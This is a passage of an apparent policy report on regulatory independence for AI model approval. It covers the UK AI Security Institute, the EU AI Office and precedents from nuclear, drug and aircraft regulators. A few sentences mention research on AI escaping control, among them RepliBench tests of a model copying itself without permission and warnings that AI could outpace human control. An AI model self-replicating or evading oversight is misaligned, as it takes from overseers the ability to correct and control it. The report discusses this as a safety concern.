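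The commitment argument predicts that politicians will be too lenient, and the administration was lenient when it wrote the general rule, cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 under pressure from the industry. The June shutdown, which came when a single company's model alarmed the administration, was severe, but it is still close to the expected pattern of weak rules followed by sudden strictness. The difference is that a warning triggered it, with no public sign that anyone had suffered harm.

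Under direct control, the government stopped the model about a day after learning of a weakness. If the danger had been as great as officials believed, a commission might have been too slow. But acting quickly doesn't require secrecy or an open-ended ban. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but end the suspension unless they published their reasons and defended them in court within a few days. *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to write such a law, although the president would still control the officials who decide when to use it.

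## Case record: the UK institute, UK regulators and the EU AI Office

British ministers have about as much legal control over the UK's AI Security Institute as the US commerce secretary has over its American counterpart, but they have used it with more restraint. The three prime ministers who have held office since the institute opened in November 2023 have changed its name, remit and parent department, but it has kept growing and publishing. Its most serious known loss of access to new models resulted from a decision in Washington.

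### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, his department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nonetheless said the institute's work "won't change".

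Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department were dealing with bias. He added that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

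That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The institute had also invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces bias in transport and emergency services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

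The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". That was probably true of most of its work. But Sunak had given the institute a wider remit, and Kyle could remove part of it without Parliament's approval.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias, and that it was unclear whether anybody else would do it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect of attention to security risks but warned that superficial checks could clear military AI systems before they were ready. She also said that evaluators must be insulated from industry partnerships.

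Khlaaf's second point applied immediately, because the government had announced a partnership with Anthropic alongside the institute's new name. A unit in Kyle's department would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services, while the institute, in the same department, tested the company's models. There is no public evidence that this made any test more lenient. Still, if the institute had the power to approve safety protocols, it would be judging a company that its own minister wanted as a partner.

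Labour had held office since July 2024, so a change of government doesn't explain the timing. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump, who had revoked Biden's AI order less than four weeks earlier. Both countries had also refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris that week. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Britain acted almost four months before the US renamed its own institute, and Kyle's letter still warned that danger might come "from the models themselves", not only from people who misuse them, a risk that the later American list left out.

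### What changed afterwards

British ministers seem to have increased the institute's money and staff, which a government that wanted to weaken it could have cut. Sunak's government gave the taskforce from which the institute grew an initial £100 million in 2023. The Associated Press's comparison with the American institute implies that the UK institute had roughly $80 million a year by November 2026. The UK institute had about 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred" technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that the institute has attracted leading specialists even though it pays less than private companies.

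The UK institute's leadership has changed without any public sign of a purge. Henry de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative, on AI, yet he runs the institute under a Labour government. By contrast, the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns from the American institute because of his past employer.

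Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A dual role like her earlier one is useful in a research body because it brings test results to the prime minister quickly, but it would be a problem in an approval body because one person would be helping to judge a model while advising a politician who might badly want it released.

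The institute's research also suggests that the new name changed less than critics feared. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that escapes human control. Two months later it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission. In July 2025 it launched a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Kyle had removed bias from the remit, but work on at least one other social harm continued. The institute's researchers studied how well chatbots change people's political opinions in a study with nearly 77,000 participants.

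In November 2026 the directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, and he read parts of their letter to a parliamentary committee. They warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, though they stressed their uncertainty (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

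Burnham published the letter the same day, whereas American officials had told their own institute to pause its reports on models. But the warning helped Burnham, who had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He said his intervention also came out of talks with leading AI companies, some of which wanted governments to act. The letter is therefore good evidence that the institute can speak bluntly about AI in general, but weaker evidence that ministers would let it publish a bad result about a company whose investment they wanted.

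### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham abolished the science and technology department in his first days in office and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced the AI Taskforce, whose job is to set overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth. The institute still works close to the people responsible for promoting AI, as it did in its old department.

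The British change gave the prime minister's staff more direct control of the testers, as the US institute's informal reporting line to the White House did for the president's staff. But the British change was formal and public, so Parliament knows which department is responsible.

One practical argument for the move is that it might give the institute more weight with other departments. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, recalls that Britain's digital service made its early progress because the Cabinet Office could force reluctant departments to cooperate. But Ball also fears that Burnham has spread AI policy across so many departments that nobody will be able to manage it. For the institute's independence, the ease of the move matters more than where the institute now sits in government. A prime minister reassigned the country's main AI testing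 body within days, and no law gave the institute a say.

### Pressure from Washington

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so developers let it test new models voluntarily. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, without giving it to the institute.

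A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security reason is believable, since a model that finds software flaws can endanger any unpatched system. But neither the British government nor the institute had any control over the decision.

The Trump administration later reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted. The day after the Telegraph's report, the Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following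 work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

Seventeen days can be most of the time available before a release. A British approver with legal power to block sales could at least have replied that it would not approve a model it had not tested. This might have forced the companies to choose between selling in Britain and doing what the White House wanted. A company whose headquarters, staff and computers are mostly in the United States would probably side with the White House, at least for a short delay. British law can protect an approver from British ministers much more easily than from a foreign government.

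### Three forms of British public body

British law offers three main ways to set up a body that would approve protocols. The weakest is a unit inside a department, such as the institute. An executive agency has its own chief executive and accounts but remains legally part of a department. (So far, this report has used "executive agency" more broadly, for any body under direct political control.) A statutory regulator has its own legal existence under an Act of Parliament. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), set up by the Energy Act 2013, is a statutory regulator with strong protection.

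| Channel of control | Unit in a department | British executive agency | ONR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The department manages the staff, who are mostly civil servants | The department normally appoints the chief executive | A minister appoints the chair and other non-executive members, and can remove them only on listed grounds |
| Instruction | Ministers can give any lawful instruction | Usually the same in law, but a published agreement leaves daily decisions to the chief executive | Ministers can give general directions, but can direct an individual regulatory decision only for national security |
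| Money | The department's budget | The department's budget, fees or both | Mostly charges on the nuclear industry |
| Remit | Ministers decide | Ministers can usually revise it | The Act lists its purposes |
| Existence | Ministers can close it | Ministers can usually close or merge it | Parliament decides |

Even a unit inside a government department has some protection from ministers. A 2010 law requires the government to recruit most civil servants on merit, and they must serve governments of any party impartially. These rules make it harder to replace scientists with political allies, but they don't stop ministers from changing the scientists' tasks or keeping a report private.

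Parliament has more freedom than Congress to protect the head of an approver from dismissal. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a ruling like *Slaughter* could not remove for-cause protection from a British regulator. But Parliament can repeal an Act by a simple majority, and a British government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it can remove the protection if it is willing to spend the time and political effort.

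### The Office for Nuclear Regulation as a model

The ONR's work is close to what an AI approver would do. A nuclear operator writes its own safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its plant is safe. ONR specialists assess the case, and the operator must then keep to the limits that follow from it. Every site license has the same 36 standard conditions, many of which require the operator to make its own safety arrangements and follow them. The ONR can also require an operator to get its consent before important stages, such as starting up a reactor. This system has most of the features of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, including the approval step that California's SB 53 leaves out.

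The rule on directions is the part most worth copying. A minister may tell the ONR how to carry out its functions in general, but may not tell it to approve a particular reactor. Defenders of insulation want roughly this division of work, in which politicians influence the general level of caution and specialists judge each case. A minister who wants a lenient decision for one operator has to loosen the rule for all operators, which is harder to hide.

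The exception for national security would cause problems if Parliament copied it into an AI law. Most nuclear safety questions have little to do with secrets or enemies, but nearly every severe risk in AI developers' safety protocols, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, is also a matter of national security. A minister could therefore use the exception in almost any AI case, and the rule would protect very little. The compromise of letting politicians block a release but never force its approval would reduce the danger, especially if ministers had to tell a parliamentary committee each time.

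Governments can also put pressure on the ONR through general policy. In 2025 Keir Starmer's government set up a taskforce on nuclear regulation, which reported that November that the system had become too cautious and costly. It proposed a single commission to coordinate the various nuclear regulators. Some may see this as political pressure on a safety regulator, others as ordinary democratic correction of the excessive caution that worries critics of insulating regulators from politics. Either way, the debate was public and concerned the whole system, so it did not favor any single operator.

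### Proposals for a British AI statute

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including legal powers to get access to models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. Filling these gaps would bring Britain close to an approval regime.

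The committee wanted politicians to keep control of at least the largest questions. It wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That would fit either a body like the ONR, provided that ministers set the general level of acceptable risk and don't rule on individual models, or a minister who decides everything personally on the institute's advice.

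Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had called for a new oversight body "with teeth" in September. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the whole AI supply chain regulated. The committee's own report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with issues such as discrimination, privacy and access to remedies. A body with such a broad remit might bring back the work on bias that Kyle had taken from the institute. But it would also have far more to do than review a few frontier developers' protocols, and it might not assign its best staff to that review.

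Ministers have left open whether to give the institute a statute or set up a British regulator. In a letter to the Commons committee's chair that September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The measures announced that day would use a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services and perhaps to require reports of serious AI incidents, but did not include a statute for the institute. On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, to verify that developers manage risks properly. He presented this as a principle for international talks and did not commit to setting up a British regulator.

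This leaves the institute exposed, though its good record can make that easy to miss. Successive governments have supported it because they wanted its work. A prime minister who didn't want it could shrink the institute, fold it into the AI Taskforce or stop it from publishing without a vote in Parliament.

### The Competition and Markets Authority

A statute doesn't always protect the head of a regulator. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and polices the power of large companies. Under its Act of Parliament, a minister can remove the chair only for reasons such as incapacity or misbehavior. In January 2025 the government nonetheless replaced the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, about halfway through his five-year term. His interim successor was Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business.

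The government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and Bokkerink agreed to step down, though nobody had accused him of misconduct. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said the next day that he had recognized it was time to make way for somebody who shared the government's strategic direction. This fits Barkow's observation that officials usually resign when asked. For-cause protection gives an official the right to refuse, but that right does little for someone who does not want to spend years fighting the government that funds the organization.

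The choice of successor raised the separate issue of industry influence, even though Gurr had left Amazon in 2020 and had since run a museum, so he was not moving straight from a regulated company to its regulator. Ministers who wanted to reassure investors had chosen a former Amazon executive while the CMA was investigating the cloud computing market, in which Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers.

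The CMA's later decisions don't appear to show it giving in to the government. A week after the minister replaced the chair, the group running the cloud inquiry provisionally recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, and it confirmed this in July 2025. That October the CMA gave Google and Apple a legal status that allows it to impose conduct requirements on them. One reason may be that the chair doesn't decide such inquiries alone. A group of independent panel members made the decision in the cloud case, and the minister had not replaced them.

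An AI approver could use the same arrangement, with a small panel of specialists deciding on each protocol. A new chair could then change the body's priorities and tone but could not easily reverse a particular decision. The chair would still have influence over several years through the budget, the choice of cases and the recruitment of senior staff. It is too soon to tell how far Gurr's appointment changed the CMA in these less visible ways, and the government's pressure for growth would have affected any chair.

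### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office does more of an approver's work than either institute. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer sends the office its safety protocol. It also sends a report on how it assessed each model's risks, normally by the time the model launches. The office can judge whether these documents meet the developer's legal duties, but its approval isn't required before a release.

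Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to back that judgment by demanding information, testing models and ordering recalls. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it can order steps short of a recall if there is a serious concern, such as reducing the risk or restricting the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

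The AI Office's powers legally belong to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office is part of the Commission's digital department and has no board, budget or legal existence of its own. Its officials have secure careers as EU civil servants, but they work under a commissioner and cannot impose fines in their own name.

The Commission has some protection from political pressure that national governments lack. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds majority. A French president who wanted a lenient decision for a French developer could lobby the Commission but could not give it orders. But the same commissioners negotiate over tariffs and defense with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and the treaty rules don't remove that conflict.

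The Commission chooses an outside scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone in their work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, and the Commission must then decide whether to investigate. Like the kind of testing body that *Slaughter* probably still allows in the United States, the panel is independent but cannot bind companies.

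Outsiders have clearly tried to influence the Commission's AI policy. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. The code came out that July, more than two months late. In November, after heavy lobbying by European and American companies, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The delay also had a practical explanation, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

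The Commission conceded less on frontier models, however. In July 2025 it publicly rejected calls to pause the act and published the code with its safety chapter intact, although Meta refused to sign. The November proposal kept the main duties for frontier developers and would have given the AI Office more to supervise. American pressure may have caused the delay to the high-risk rules, but it did not produce a similar delay to the rules that mattered most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

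Cases under other EU laws show how such pressure can affect individual decisions. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine on Google over its advertising business after the trade commissioner objected, according to Reuters. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate on trade. In December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

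In both cases the Commission went ahead despite the threats. But in the Google case, a commissioner with no responsibility for competition law delayed a decision that specialists had prepared. Recalling an American company's best model would be far more provocative than either fine. The AI Office could recommend a recall on technical grounds, but the commissioners would decide, knowing that the US government might respond with tariffs.

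## Comparable approvals: nuclear plants, medicines and aircraft

Regulators have long approved dangerous products on evidence that the makers supply. A reactor operator writes the safety analysis for its own plant, a drug company runs the trials of its own medicine, and an aircraft manufacturer tests its own design. In the United States, Congress protected the nuclear regulator's members from dismissal without cause, but not the heads of the medicines and aviation regulators. Regulators with and without this protection have given way to pressure. In the one case where outsiders completely overturned a political decision, they succeeded because a judge could compare the decision with the regulator's own written record.

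### Nuclear power: splitting the regulator from the promoter

From 1954, US law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s, scientists at one of the commission's laboratories updated an earlier estimate and found that a worst-case reactor accident might kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the result until 1973. The scientists had assumed that nearly every safeguard failed, so officials had some reason to think the result would mislead people. But a body with no stake in the industry's growth could have published it with that caveat.

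Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave nuclear research and development to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five members with staggered five-year terms. Much of the old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old attitude of promoting nuclear power remained at the NRC. It also recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, because it thought the NRC lacked leadership. President Jimmy Carter instead kept the five-member commission and gave its chair more power.

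Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2011 a power company disclosed that the agency had asked it in 2007 to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting about the company's plant. The agency's failure at the Fukushima Daiichi plant was more serious. According to an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament, the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power there. It also knew that the operator had not prepared for this, but didn't order the operator to prepare. The tsunami of March 2011 caused three meltdowns at the plant.

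In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent and can remove them only on listed grounds. The law also restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The government wanted reactors back in service, but none restarted under the new standards until August 2015. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

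Japan changed the regulator's ministry, legal protection and safety standards at the same time, after a disaster had turned much of the public against nuclear power. It's therefore hard to say how much of the new strictness came from the separation. The government also kept its power over appointments. In 2014 a seismologist whom the industry considered too strict left the authority at the end of his term, and one of the new members was a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

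### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to decide on any application for a new reactor and 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress took a similar job away from the regulator in 1974. But Congress had also pressed for speed in 2024, when it passed a bipartisan law requiring the commission to put more weight on efficiency and the benefits of nuclear power.

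Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat he had first appointed in 2020. He gave none of the causes the statute required. A White House spokesperson said organizations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals. The remaining commissioners then had to carry out the order knowing that Trump might dismiss them too, although *Slaughter* did not make such dismissals lawful until a year later.

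A month later Politico's E&E News reported, citing unnamed sources, that a member of Trump's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had tested. The final rule of October 2026, however, lets applicants use the departments' test data but still requires them to meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It was the first major change to reactor regulations that the commission had finalized under the order, and the deadline for finishing all of them was a month away.

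*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision. They were most concerned about a plan to drop the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and to rely on fixed thresholds instead. NRC engineers can formally record their disagreement, and Murray and Kaptur asked for every formal dissent by staff, along with the commissioners' votes.

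In November the commission also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created to review reactor hazards. The committee will concentrate on new designs and the most important safety issues, partly so that the NRC can meet the order's deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The narrower role could free the experts from routine work, but fewer decisions will get an outside opinion.

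Approvals have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC's staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming well ahead of the original schedule, and the commissioners authorized construction early in 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that the commission approved a reactor its own engineers thought unsafe. Its chair, Ho Nieh, argues that rising demand for electricity requires quicker licensing and that independence "does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Critics had called the NRC too slow for decades, so faster reviews alone are not a sign of pressure. A better test would be how the commissioners handle a weak application from a company the White House favors, but no such case has come to light.

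### Plan B and the courts

US law gives the health secretary the power to approve medicines, and the secretary has delegated it to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA scientists normally make the decisions, but Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, was an exception under two presidents from different parties.

The FDA approved Plan B as a prescription drug in 1999. The pill works best within a day of unprotected sex, so having to see a doctor first can make it useless. In February 2001, 66 organizations petitioned the FDA to let women of any age buy it without a prescription. The agency's reviewers agreed with much of the scientific case but wanted a study of how people would use the pill. The FDA took more than five years to answer the petition.

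The manufacturer applied for the same change in April 2003. That day, the FDA's commissioner, Mark McClellan, discussed the application with an adviser to President George W. Bush. This and much of the later history emerged through a lawsuit the petitioners filed in January 2005, in which FDA officials had to testify under oath and hand over internal documents.

FDA scientists usually propose the members of the outside panels that advise on medicines, but for this panel McClellan's office proposed its own candidates. A senior official testified that many of them had been very active in the anti-abortion movement and that the office had rejected many qualified people the scientists had proposed. The panel nevertheless voted 23 to 4 in favor of approval in December 2003. The FDA refused the application in 2004, and later refused another application, limited to women aged 16 and over.

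Two senators then put pressure on the FDA from the other side by blocking the confirmation of Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, until the health secretary promised a decision by September 2005. The Senate confirmed Crawford in July, but he broke the promise. In 2006 the FDA allowed women aged 18 and over to buy Plan B without a prescription. There was evidence that it did so to get Crawford's successor confirmed.

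In March 2009, in *Tummino v. Torti*, Judge Edward Korman ruled that the FDA had acted in bad faith over the morning-after pill. He found that its commissioner had decided at the request of "political actors" to keep the prescription rule for girls of 16 and under, before the agency's scientists had finished their reviews. The FDA had claimed that pharmacists could enforce an age limit of 18 but not 17, which Korman thought lacked all credibility. He ordered the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the pill without a prescription. But he sent the question of younger girls back to the FDA, because Congress had given it that decision and President Barack Obama had just chosen new leaders for it.

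The FDA took almost three more years to rule on the petition. It told the petitioners' lawyers it would wait for a new application from a manufacturer, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*. The manufacturer applied in February 2011, and by December the FDA was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, to refuse. Hamburg obeyed but published a statement the same day saying she had reviewed the evidence herself and agreed with her scientists.

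Sebelius argued that the manufacturer's studies had not covered the youngest girls who could become pregnant. She noted that about a tenth of girls have their first period by about age 11. Obama defended her decision the next day. Five days after her order, the FDA also denied the petition.

In April 2013 Korman, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, struck down that denial as arbitrary. He relied mainly on the rule that an agency may change a settled policy if it says so and explains why, but may not ignore the policy in one case. The FDA had often relied on data from older patients when it approved medicines for teenagers. It also let shops sell drugs that were unsafe for children, as long as the label said so. Korman called the secretary's intervention perhaps the most significant departure from the agency's practice. In a passage quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, he added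 that her reasons were so unpersuasive that they called her good faith into question.

This time the judge ordered the FDA to remove the restrictions. When government lawyers asked him to suspend the order during an appeal, he gave them only until the following Monday to ask a higher court (JURIST, *Federal judge declines to delay order on emergency contraception*, 2013). The FDA then lifted all limits on age and place of sale for the one-pill version and dropped its appeal (Fisher, *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach*, 2022).

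These results did not require dismissing an FDA commissioner. The Bush administration influenced the FDA through appointments, private contacts and delay, which was hard to prove without sworn testimony. Sebelius gave a written order in her own name, as defenders of political control say accountable officials should. Her decision was also much easier to challenge, because Hamburg's statement and the scientists' reviews were already public. Even so, women waited more than twelve years after the first petition.

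### Vaccines and vouchers

The FDA's approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2025 is the best-documented recent dispute, because the agency released its internal memos. On 1 April its career scientists concluded that Novavax's vaccine was safe and effective enough for everyone aged 12 and over. In May the agency approved it only for people aged 65 and over and others at high risk. The Trump administration had just put Vinay Prasad in charge of vaccines after ousting his predecessor. Prasad wrote that he disagreed with the reviewers, arguing that the risk of severe disease had fallen, so even rare harms from the vaccine might now outweigh its benefits for healthy people. He also restricted a Moderna vaccine, in a document headed "Center Director Override Memo".

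The health department denied that this was political and said Prasad had weighed all the evidence. Heads of the vaccine center had overruled reviewers before, though not often. But according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*, the leader of the Novavax review team recorded that the changes followed requests by Prasad and by a special assistant to the commissioner. FDA officials told CBS that such direct involvement by political appointees was virtually unprecedented. Outside scientists can use the memos to compare Prasad's reasons with the reviewers', though the memos can't establish whether he was right about the vaccines.

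In February 2026 Prasad refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, reportedly against the advice of career staff. Moderna had tested it in a trial of 40,000 people, and Fortune (2026) reports that he faulted the trial for not including a vaccine recommended for people of 65 and over. The company replied that it had agreed its plans with the FDA in 2024 (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*). Two weeks after the refusal, the agency reversed its decision under pressure from scientists and the industry (CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*). It approved the vaccine on 5 August, after Moderna promised a further study (ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026)). Industry pressure probably led to a better decision here, but a small company might not have been able to apply it.

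In these vaccine disputes, political appointees were stricter than the specialists, but the same leadership created a faster route for products it favored. Since June 2025 the FDA has given some companies vouchers for a decision in one to two months. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion article by a former FDA official and a law professor, objects that Congress never authorized the program, that the agency hasn't defined who qualifies, and that political appointees can choose who gets the vouchers. The commissioner who championed it, Marty Makary, suggested that a drug's price might be a factor. An administration that can speed up an approval in return for a lower price could ask for other favors. Anthropic's promises to the government in June 2026, while its models were offline, show how this could happen in AI.

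Makary resigned in May 2026, after disputes with drug companies, vaping lobbyists and anti-abortion groups. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., reportedly decided that he should go, with White House approval, according to This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026). Makary has since accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists (Raw Story, *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims*, 2026), though he is not a neutral witness, having lost his job. In November the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him, and by December the agency had its second acting head since he left, an adviser to Kennedy (Scripps News, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). According to analysts in Gardner's *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (2026), the withdrawal shouldn't disrupt the FDA. A large career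 staff can keep reviewing medicines without a permanent leader, but a small body such as the US institute would find it harder to keep working without one.

### Aircraft and the delegation to Boeing

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, has a five-year term but no protection from dismissal. The term has given little security. In September 2024 the FAA proposed to fine Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk called for Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, to resign. Whitaker left on the day Trump returned to office, less than a third of the way through his term, but did not say that Musk was the reason.

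The most serious failure of aircraft approval in recent decades, that of the Boeing 737 MAX, had more to do with the FAA's reliance on the manufacturer than with presidents. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it appoint employees of the manufacturer to check compliance on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose most of these people itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

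A House committee investigation that ended in 2020 found pressure both on Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf and within the FAA itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those employees said they had perceived potential undue pressure. At the FAA, several specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Boeing argued that a redesign would be impractical, and FAA managers sided with Boeing over their own specialists. The aircraft was nearly finished by then, which created the same commitment problem as a trained model does.

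Software caused the crashes, not the rudder cables. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft might stall. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

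China and the European Union grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States, where it stayed out of service for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who works on the agency's behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for newly built MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

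Congress had encouraged delegation. A law telling the FAA to use it more fully took effect less than a month before the first crash.

### Comparing the regulators

| | NRC | FDA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Five commissioners with fixed terms, open to dismissal at will since *Slaughter* | One commissioner under the health secretary, open to dismissal at will | One administrator under the transportation secretary, with a five-year term but open to dismissal at will |
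| Separation from promotion | Since 1975, though the 2025 order pulls the other way | Its task is public health, and it has no general duty to promote the industry | Congress removed most of its duty to promote aviation in 1996 |
| Published reasons | Staff safety reviews and commissioners' votes | Scientific reviews of approved products and, since 2025, many refusal letters | Few, because certification files contain company secrets |
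| Court review | Open to companies and to outsiders whom the NRC admits to the licensing case | Open to companies and to people who can show concrete harm | Available, but outsiders rarely challenge a design approval |
| Technical staff | Its own engineers, plus an expert committee | A large scientific staff, plus outside panels | Its own engineers, who oversee many company employees |

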